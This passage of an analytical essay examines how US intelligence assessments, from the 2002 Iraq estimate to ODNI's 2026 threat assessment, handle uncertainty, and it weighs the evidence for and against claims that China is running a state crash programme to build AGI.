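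The agencies wrote the October estimate in about three weeks, because senators wanted one before they voted on going to war. Most agencies cited the tubes as important evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected that evidence but believed, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted neither claim, and wrote in its dissent that Iraq's known activities did not make "a compelling case". After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

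Members of Congress could read the dissent in the classified estimate. The public got a shorter white paper with phrases such as "we judge" removed, so that opinions read like facts. The white paper said that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts, and it left out the State Department's wider doubts. Kaufmann partly blames the government's control of secret intelligence, which let officials publish the alarming parts and keep the doubts classified.

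Historians still argue over whether political pressure also distorted the classified estimate. Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and need the agencies' apparent agreement to win support for it. He thinks this happened in 2002, when the judgments on Iraq became firmer without much new evidence. But a presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no analyst who changed a judgment under pressure. It blamed poor sources and an old assumption that Saddam Hussein must be hiding weapons, as he had before. Robert Jervis also thought the failure was mainly analytical, and pointed out that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war believed much the same.

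The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding does not clear them. Bad analysis probably explains most of the errors in the classified estimate, since foreign services made similar mistakes. But it cannot explain why officials told the public that the tubes were suitable only for a nuclear programme when they could have known that the government's experts disagreed.

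### Directive 203

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2004, in response to both the September 2001 attacks and Iraq, to oversee the intelligence agencies and take responsibility for the quality of their analysis. *IC Analytic Standards*, a government web page, dates the first standards to 2007 and the latest revision to June 2023. ODNI sets out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended in 2022.

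The directive tells analysts to describe how good their sources are and to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. They should consider other explanations, name the signs that would change their minds, and explain any change from earlier reports. When they express a probability, they must use terms from a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% |
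| unlikely | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and describes the quality of the evidence behind it. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give even odds that a rival has a secret laboratory, but have low confidence in that estimate because the only evidence is one informant's story.

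If analysts had followed these rules in 2002, they would have presented both explanations for Iraq's aluminum tubes, rockets and centrifuges, and named the evidence that could decide between them. They would also have warned readers that much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, whom German intelligence had not let American officers question. But confidence labels alone would not have been enough, since the 2002 estimate included them and some of its worst errors were labeled high confidence.

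### The AI passage, line by line

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, published ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March. Its section on AI, about a page long, begins by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and adds that humans must keep control of it. The first statement is a commonplace and the second is a widely shared policy view, so neither is intelligence about a foreign country.

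ODNI then wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage". Much of the passage depends on this assumption. The directive tells analysts to state such assumptions and explain what would follow if they were false, and this one might be false. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a House committee by a policy director at the America First Policy Institute, called China "a fast-following adversary". If China can follow quickly and cheaply, going first brings less of an advantage than ODNI implied.

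In the next sentence, ODNI warned that the "robust progress" of other powers is challenging American economic and security advantages, but it did not name the powers, define "robust" or cite any evidence. The lines on warfare are partly firmer because AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. ODNI also listed things that AI "has the potential" to do, such as help design weapons. That phrase is not on the directive's scale, and it could mean a 2 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. In a paragraph on chips, ODNI explained why every major country wants to make them but did not estimate how many China can make.

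ODNI also publicly judged that the American lead is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". China's 2017 national AI plan gives this judgment some support. It notes that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and argues that China must seize the initiative. But according to the plan, China also wanted AI to revive economic growth and help care for an ageing population, so it would have invested in AI anyway.

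In ODNI's section on space, the agencies warned that making American satellites safer would create a "security dilemma" for rivals and probably encourage them to seek new weapons. They did not consider whether a faster American AI effort would speed up China's. Addressing that question would have helped readers decide whether racing is wise.

The passage ends with China, which ODNI called the "most capable competitor" and described as spreading AI widely with the help of a large talent pool and government money, among other strengths. A month later, Mahmood's testimony listed talent, capital and semiconductors as weaknesses of China's. Both could be right if China has many engineers but few of the very best, or plenty of state money but little private investment. The passage gives no evidence that would let a reader check.

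The AI section contains no term from the directive's probability scale. The agencies used such terms freely elsewhere in the assessment and gave al-Qaeda's probable membership as a range of 15,000 to 28,000.

### China's goal for 2030

Newspapers are most likely to quote ODNI's claim that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". ODNI gave no source for it, but the date matches China's 2017 AI plan, which is probably the main public source. The agencies may also have secret evidence.

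The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and reach a world-leading level overall by 2030, when it would also become 世界主要人工智能创新中心. The disputed word, 主要, means "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, so the phrase can mean either the world's main AI innovation centre or one of several major ones.

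Translations of the plan's goal differ. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the version English-speaking researchers usually cite, has "the world's primary AI innovation center". The English summary by China's State Council, which issued the plan, has the more modest "a global innovation center". China Daily's *人工智能规划* (2017), which explains the Chinese term for the plan, has "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". The Chinese text also says that AI should be world-leading 总体, or "overall". China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) translates this as "generally", and *Full Translation* omits it.

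The plan's statement of objectives does not mention the United States, but early commentators did. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), in the English edition of a Chinese trade magazine, added that China might surpass the United States in the process. This is a fair inference if the goal is to be the world's main centre, since another country was then in first place, but a weaker one if the goal is to be one of several. The official English versions don't settle which goal was meant, because they might have been softened for foreigners.

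Even in the strongest translation, the plan is evidence only of ambition. It acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Many of its targets were commercial, such as a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. ODNI could have met its own standard by quoting the plan as evidence and then separately judging whether China was likely to succeed. Mahmood did roughly that when he accepted the 2030 ambition but told Congress that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities".

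Gabbard's prepared statement for the Senate hearing (Gabbard, 2026) made the question less clear. It repeated the line about 2030, then said that even if China "does completely overtake the U.S.", using AI on a large scale would carry risks. The sentence would make more sense with "does not". If "not" was left out by mistake, the error turned a reassuring aside into an alarming one. The passage gave no probability that readers could use to check the wording.

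### What changed from 2025

ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025) was more specific about China, as a comparison of its technology passage with the later one shows.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's aim for 2030 | "almost certainly" has a strategy to become the "most influential AI power" | "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" |
| Where China leads | voice and image recognition, video analytics, mass surveillance | no field named |
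| China's armed forces | "probably" plan to use language models for deception and fake news | no Chinese plans described |
| Chips | progress with 7-nanometre chips, but trouble making good ones in volume | no estimate for China |
| Effect of the US lead | not discussed | drives others to compete |

In the 2025 edition, "almost certainly" applied to whether China had such a strategy, not to whether it would work, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*, a press report on that edition, dropped the phrase and wrote that Beijing "seeks to displace" the United States. ODNI's 2026 version does the same. The directive says regular reports should tell readers when a judgment has changed, but the 2026 passage does not explain the new wording.

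The loss of detail matters more. The 2025 edition described China's strengths and what was holding it back, so outsiders could check both against later events. *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (Defense One, 2026) observes that AI had a larger place in the 2026 edition, but that edition gave outsiders less to check. Its AI section doesn't mention AGI or estimate how far behind China is. It does make clear that the United States leads, and the CIA's director was still referring to an American lead in AI models in December, according to Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

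The missing sources are easy to excuse, because this is an unclassified summary mainly about threats in the coming year, and ODNI offered policymakers more information in a classified setting. The directive also lets agencies apply its standards in a way that suits each product. The missing probabilities are harder to excuse, since ODNI judged in public that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Unclassified reports can include rival explanations too. In 2025 ODNI reported the CIA's view that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one and described both hypotheses, though it left out that the CIA had only low confidence in its view.

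So the AI passage is more vague than inflated. Officials can quote the 2030 sentence to argue that America is about to lose, or the sentence about the American lead to reassure people. Montgomery and Yang (2026) argue in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the assessment as a whole underestimates America's adversaries, especially their cyber operations and China's strategy towards Taiwan, but they approve of how it treats AI.

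### Independence and collection

The standards also require analysts to keep their judgments free of political preference, which is difficult if they fear for their jobs. In May 2025 Gabbard fired Mike Collins, the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy. The council coordinates the agencies' joint judgments, including the annual threat assessment. According to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025), the firings came a week after a council memo was released that contradicted statements the administration had used to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants.

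Gabbard's office said the two officials opposed President Trump, and a spokesperson told The Hill that Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee replied that such a serious accusation required evidence (Himes, *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC*, 2025). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the officials were punished for an unwelcome judgment.

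The upheaval continued in June 2026, when an acting director removed about 50 people within days, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) reports that by November a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some dismissed staff to return. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning to keep quiet because of firings and the removal of security clearances. The directive provides an ombudsman for analysts who think politics has distorted their work, but the ombudsman reports to a deputy director in the same office.

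None of this shows that anyone altered the AI passage. The Venezuelan dispute had nothing to do with AI, and the cuts of June 2026 came after the assessment. Rovner's theory does give a reason to check for political pressure, because the administration had publicly committed itself to winning an AI race. If it were pressuring analysts, their judgments should have become more alarming as the policy became more contested. The 2026 edition dropped the qualifier from the 2025 wording about 2030, but it also attributed some of the competition to American success, which a politician promoting an AI race is unlikely to have requested.

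Intelligence agencies also need better evidence about Chinese companies, which do most of China's AI research. On 8 September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference in Washington that competing with China required different intelligence targets, because much of the relevant information was in the private sector. Reports differ on how far Ellis went. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, does not quote Ellis directly on spying on Chinese companies. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) says Ellis "implied" that American agencies were spying on Beijing. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) says Ellis claimed that Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology firms were legitimate targets.

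China's Ministry of Commerce protested that the United States was breaking its own rules, citing American orders from 2014 and 2022 that prohibit collecting foreign trade secrets to help American companies compete. Those orders do not stop the CIA from investigating a Chinese model's capabilities for national security reasons. But Ellis had given the ministry some reason for suspicion in May 2025, when he told Axios that a top priority was to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI and other fields.

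Spying on Chinese labs might reduce threat inflation, as the U-2 did. If the CIA knew what models a lab had not released, or how many chips it was using, it could replace guesses with observations. The spying would also raise the same problems of secrecy and provocation as the U-2. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) argues that a broader definition of threat gives the CIA more missions and more money. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has its own reasons for writing this, but the Air Force had a similar interest in counting Soviet bombers.

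### Warnings that are harder to inflate

The directive already contains most of what a better warning would need. An improved version of the 2030 sentence might run as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

> China's 2017 plan calls for world-leading AI by 2030. The best Chinese models are now 4 to 10 months behind American ones on our tests. China is unlikely (20–45 percent) to lead on those tests at the end of 2030. The State Department's analysts put the chance below 20 percent. We would raise our estimate if Chinese factories began making advanced chips in large numbers.

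The range in the second sentence would show readers how uncertain the agencies were and make it harder for a politician to claim that China was already ahead. However, people who want a bigger budget tend to quote the alarming end of any range, as they did with Soviet missiles. The agencies would also have to choose a test, and a rival can lead on one test and trail on another. A narrow range for models that China has not released might reveal that the CIA has a source inside a lab.

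Publishing the dissent, with the name of the agency, would correct the worst fault of the 2002 white paper. The directive requires analysts to tell their customers about significant disagreements, but does not require them to tell the public. However, dissent can be self-serving, as when the Army and Navy gave low missile estimates that suited their budgets, and officials can quote whichever agency they like. After the firings of 2025, publication could also put the dissenters' jobs at risk. Naming only the agency would protect them a little, though in a small office everyone would know who they were.

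If the agencies declare their indicators in advance, they can't as easily treat every new event as confirmation. Chip production is a reasonable indicator, because the 2025 edition named it as China's difficulty. Others might be how a downloadable Chinese model performs on questions its developers have never seen, or signs that Beijing is pooling the country's computing power. But China would then know what to hide or fake. Indicators also go out of date. An analyst watching only for huge clusters of chips would have missed DeepSeek's R1.

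Checking the agencies' judgments against later events would show whether they tend to overstate or understate threats. If they publish ten judgments that they call "very likely", which means at least 80 percent, and they are well calibrated, eight or more should usually come true. The chance of five or fewer coming true would be only about 3 percent, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. This calculation assumes that the ten judgments are independent, which the missile-gap estimates were not.

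ODNI already has a programme that rates analytic reports against the writing standards, but a well-argued report can still be wrong. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questions whether even those ratings are reliable and valid. Scoring forecasts against events would be slower, and analysts might respond by making only safe predictions. It could also penalise a warning that worked. If the agencies warned that China would soon overtake the United States, and Washington acted and prevented it, the forecast would count as a miss.

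Someone outside the agencies would have to do, or at least check, the scoring. The congressional intelligence committees are the obvious choice, but they would need the classified forecasts. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the flow of intelligence to Congress has slowed and in some cases temporarily stopped.

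## The claim that China has a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2017–2026

The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment did not mention AGI. Outside the intelligence agencies, however, Americans have warned since at least 2017 that China is running a crash programme to build it, or soon will be. They often compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. That is a strong claim, because the US government directed and paid for the Manhattan Project, which had a single goal. Beijing could want China to lead the world in AI, and Chinese companies could want to build AGI, without such a programme.

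### "I've heard things"

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz discuss their reporting for the article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", in a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

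When the officials asked for evidence, Altman answered "I've heard things", and further requests produced nothing, according to Somatirtha in *Did Sam Altman Mislead US Officials*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", as Transformer also reports.

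This account depends on what officials remembered about private meetings years later. OpenAI has disputed a different story in the article, that it seriously considered a plan to play world leaders off against each other (PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*), but that denial does not cover the China meetings. If the officials remember correctly, Altman's claim was threat inflation, because he stated as fact something he could not support. He may still have believed it. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, and someone who heard about it second-hand could have mistaken a public industrial policy for a secret crash programme.

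### From plans to an awakening

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made the more modest claim that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The warning was about China's strength in AI generally, for which there was plenty of public evidence, and did not depend on China having an AGI programme.

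It also seems to have had more effect than Altman's. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, moved to a White House technology post. According to a WIRED investigation that Transformer cites, he was among the officials behind the October 2022 chip export controls. By then, some of those officials were worried about AGI too.

The atomic comparison returned in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen considered American AI labs badly protected against Chinese spies, and recalled how Soviet agents had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. If Andreessen was right, China could take the American labs' results and would not need a large AGI programme of its own.

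In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the US government might run and protect a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and credits the essay with bringing that idea from Silicon Valley into the mainstream.

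Aschenbrenner forecast that the Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so in June 2024. Such a warning can be reasonable without any evidence of a Chinese programme. It is also hard to disprove, because each year that the forecast does not come true, its defenders can say that it still will. Soon afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

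### The commission's 793 pages

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Five months earlier, warnings had described such a race as something still to come.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The report does document China's wish to lead in AI and to make its industry resilient to American restrictions. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. Reuters had printed Helberg's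 claim unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report.

The strongest part of Lovely's article is the argument that if the commission had solid evidence that China is racing, the report should have included it. Lovely does not claim that China is not racing. The article also lists technical mistakes, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes suggest careless drafting but are not evidence about China. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Ordinary commercial progress might produce the first, but most people call the second superintelligence. Without knowing which the commission meant, no one could say whether China was pursuing it.

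Lovely also argues that China's 2017 target for the size of its AI industry implies ordinary growth, not the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AGI. That is true of 2017, but the target can't show what Beijing wanted seven years later, after ChatGPT. Lovely's comparison with the missile gap is, if anything, generous to the commission. American intelligence agencies had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and given their reasons, whereas the commission published no such estimate of Chinese work on AGI.

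The commission's recommendation can be defended without Helberg's claim. If the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and a rival could start work in secret, then waiting for proof might mean losing. The scientists who urged Washington to build an atomic bomb reasoned this way about Germany, though they had very little intelligence about its work. The commissioners may also have had information they could not publish. But the argument about secrecy supports only the claim that China could start a programme without America noticing, whereas Helberg said that it had already started one. Transformer notes that Helberg, now an under secretary of state, is an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. That connection is a reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't make him wrong.

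### Gwern's question

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern mostly agreed with Lovely's article in a comment, which Lovely added to it in full. Gwern passed on what Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster, had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project. He described a scientific culture that avoided daring leaps but did excellent work once the government had set a clear objective. People had a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years if anything important happened, and nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without explicit support from the top.

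Gwern took Hsu's account seriously because Hsu had spent years predicting that Chinese science would overtake the West, and so had no obvious reason to play down China's efforts. Still, people working on a secret programme would not have described it to a visiting podcaster, so the account is better evidence of the industry's mood than of whether such a programme existed. And if the main thing missing was an order from the top, one order could change the situation quickly.

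Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won. If it built AGI a year before China, and Xi Jinping responded by declaring an emergency and starting a Chinese programme, Washington could spend the year hacking Chinese labs, threatening air strikes, selling China access or simply enjoying the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubted that supporters of a race had a plan they would be willing to carry out. Gwern thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once it was obvious that Germany had no rival bomb. The question is just as hard if Helberg was right about China.

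By 2025, talk of a race no longer depended much on claims about a Chinese programme. Beall (2025) told a House committee that there was a race toward superintelligence, but described it as one of "humanity against time and our own creation". A month later, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), President Trump said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and would win it. He was boasting, but if he was right, the American effort was not a response to a Chinese one.

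### What Beijing has published

The AI+ initiative, China's plan for spreading AI through industry, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. According to Transformer, its most urgent aims are to help the economy and address demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This is weak evidence against a secret programme, since a government with one would be unlikely to describe it in a plan for industry. It is better evidence of what Beijing is asking ministries and companies to do.

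Unlike AI+, the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording does not commit the government to a method, a budget or a date, but it does put AGI in the country's most important planning document.

Party journals give some idea of how officials are supposed to understand the plan. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* that AI was a new kind of "production tool" and rejected the idea of building a separate mind. Yang listed China's weaknesses as dependence on others for advanced training chips, incomplete software and a habit of following Western breakthroughs. Yang's remedy relies partly on the "new whole-nation system", China's term for concentrating state resources on a chosen goal, which Yang said could protect long and risky basic research.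 A Chinese Manhattan Project would probably work through the same system, but Yang wanted to use it to make China self-reliant in AI.

Chinese writers, like American ones, think there is a race, and they talk about it openly. In September the policy writer Zhou Li wrote that the major countries were competing to seize the "commanding heights" of future development, and a video from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, promoted AI-driven science as a way to achieve "asymmetric" overtaking. These writers want China to win in industry and science, which is a different aim from building a machine that can do everything a person can.

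The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer in meaning to the English one than its milder sound implies. Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. But an expert interviewed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* calls AGI an "information processing tool" that "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence", a definition many Americans would accept. The interview separates AGI much more sharply from superintelligence, which it describes as a life-like entity that people might not understand or control. In January 2026 a People's Daily commentator drew a similar contrast, remarking that people talk about AGI with enthusiasm.

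### Choice or necessity

Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's chips, which it calls a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI by the American method. It also notes that the Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

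Neither figure is strong evidence, because Zhipu is a fairly small company and the comparison leaves out what giants such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own revenues. Whether the government pools companies' chips is a good test for a Manhattan Project but not for the pursuit of AGI, since American companies are pursuing AGI without such pooling.

It is unclear why China spends less. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) writes that China follows a different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and calls the Chinese argument against relying on large language models self-serving. Yang's article can be read either way, because Yang rejects the Western "brute-force aesthetic" of piling up chips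 and electricity but also complains that China cannot get enough of the chips.

The present evidence cannot show whether the restraint is a choice or a necessity. If it is a necessity, Chinese spending on very large training runs should jump as soon as Huawei can make enough good chips or Washington agrees to sell them; if it is a choice, it should last even when chips become plentiful.

### What the labs want

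The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they disagree with one another, and with Americans, about what it is. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. An American analyst who looked only for huge clusters of chips could therefore miss a Chinese AGI project that relied on robots.

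Some Chinese labs also want AI that improves itself. Many researchers regard this as the most dangerous route to superintelligence, because progress might accelerate beyond human control if each version were better than the last at designing its successor. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions have written a paper that sorts self-improving systems into five levels of autonomy, according to 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes an earlier Chinese paper, from about 2015, whose author hoped that a self-improving "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity.

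The labs' work so far is more modest. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an explainer for Chinese readers, describes how the video company Kuaishou uses AI agents to propose changes, write code and test new versions against old ones with real users. The explainer finds no public evidence, from China or anywhere else, that an improved system becomes better at making the next improvement.

jacquesthibs concludes from statements like these that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits the distinction in the Chinese press. But the position may not be stable, since a company that builds a fully self-training model may get something closer to superintelligence than it planned.

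### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article about a possible "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), in which AI might pursue aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knows of no stronger warning about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

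Readers disagree about how to translate 智能爆发. "Intelligence explosion" is the English term for runaway self-improvement, but some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only very fast progress. The difference matters little for the question of risk, because the warning about human survival is clear in either translation. It matters more for understanding what the Party thinks is technically possible, because a burst might come from better chips and more researchers, whereas an explosion means that AI itself is doing the research.

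It is also uncertain how far the article reflects the leadership's view, since it may be only the journal's own. It discusses catastrophe but does not call for slowing down. This is consistent with the line Xi had taken in July, when he asked for AI to run "both fast and steady", like a fine horse. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless.

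A warning of this kind shows that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but not what they want to do about it. In the United States, the same belief has led some people to call for a pause and others for a Manhattan Project. The Party has another reason for caution. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control, and a machine that no one can control would threaten the Party along with everyone else. But a leadership that thought an intelligence explosion was coming anyway might decide it should control the first one.

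### A messy mix

Heuer's method of testing each piece of evidence against competing explanations gives roughly this result for China's aims:

| Evidence | State crash programme for AGI | Companies pursue AGI, state promotes AI generally | Applications only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ leaves out AGI | possible, if secret | fits | fits well |
| Five-Year Plan would "explore" paths to AGI | possible | fits well | fits poorly |
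| No pooling of computing power | fits poorly | fits well | fits well |
| Lab leaders want AGI and self-training models | fits | fits well | fits poorly |
| *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion | fits | fits | fits poorly |

The middle explanation is the strongest. The evidence against a crash programme is mostly that nobody has seen one, which matters only to the extent that outsiders would notice it. They could easily miss a few chips in a secret laboratory, but a project as large as those of the American companies would need data centres and power supplies that satellites could photograph.

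The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, came to a similar view in August 2026 in *Superpowers and AGI*. The paper considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and describes the country's approach as "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It judges that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and might never be.

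This verdict is less quotable than Helberg's but much easier to defend. Under it, Chinese officials, companies and scientists may want different things, as their American counterparts do. Its weakness is that a mix of four interpretations can fit almost any news. If China announced a national AGI laboratory, or dropped AGI from its next plan, either could count as one part of the mix growing. To be useful as a warning, the verdict has to come with signs that would show which way China is moving. CNAS does recommend that Washington track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems.

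CNAS also questions whether the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate. The country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, at a cost that made it better than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed. This weakens the case for racing on a small chance that a rival has started, because that case depends on how large and permanent the prize is.

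### Mirror imaging in both directions

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading", because American companies are pursuing superintelligence while Beijing has long-term development goals. On this reading, Americans have assumed that China shares Silicon Valley's goals. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that in the United States AGI is "a heroic narrative" in which one lab takes humanity into a new era, and that most Chinese discussion is not as messianic.

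This is a fair criticism of Helberg, who offered no Chinese evidence. But the critics can make a similar mistake by assuming that Beijing will stay pragmatic. In September 2026 the blogger Parekh (2026) wrote in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* that the Chinese were not writing essays about catastrophic risk like those of American lab leaders. In Parekh's summary, China notes the American essays and then "pragmatically ships". Two months later *Qiushi* was warning about human survival. Parekh had described the evidence of the time reasonably well, but "pragmatic" had come to sound like a permanent national trait.

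A pragmatic government would still want AGI if it came to look achievable and useful for growth. Chinese leaders also have large hopes for AI. The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay by the scholar Di Dongsheng, contrasts an American "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" with Beijing's interest in practical uses, but then describes Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems as "no less messianic".

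Americans who wrongly believe that China has an AGI programme may cut safety work and spend heavily to win a race that China is not running. Those who wrongly assume that China will always prefer factory robots to AGI may fail to notice when its priorities change.

### Could the talk create the programme?

Transformer's article, based on a study co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the AGI race is a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders would have to notice the American talk, believe it described a real plan, and start a programme in response that they would not otherwise have wanted.

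On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). A Chinese analyst could cite that order, along with a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, as proof that Washington had a superintelligence programme. The analyst would have more evidence than Helberg produced about China, but the conclusion would still be misleading, because the order only changes a name and Congress need not follow the commission's advice.

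Not everyone who hears the talk believes it. The scholar Jiang Yuhao scorned the order, arguing that a new name would not solve the problem that huge American investment in AI has barely raised productivity outside the technology industry. Di expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. People who think a rival is wasting money have little reason to copy it. Hsu's sources in 2024, months after Aschenbrenner's essay, also seemed content to let the Americans go first.

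Since then AGI has appeared in the Five-Year Plan and the intelligence explosion has been discussed in *Qiushi*. These changes are consistent with American talk having an effect, but also with Chinese officials simply having watched AI get much better, and progress between 2024 and 2026 was fast enough to explain them. Chinese documents that cited American speeches as the reason for a new programme would support the first explanation. Yang instead stresses the "external blockade", meaning restrictions on technology, and says that outside pressure often stimulates innovation. This suggests that American actions matter more than American talk, though the talk helped win support for those actions.

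Gwern's comment describes another way a Chinese programme could begin. If the United States built AGI and displayed it, China and other countries would know that it could be done and would hurry to build their own, even if nobody had ever mentioned a race.

### What a finding could justify

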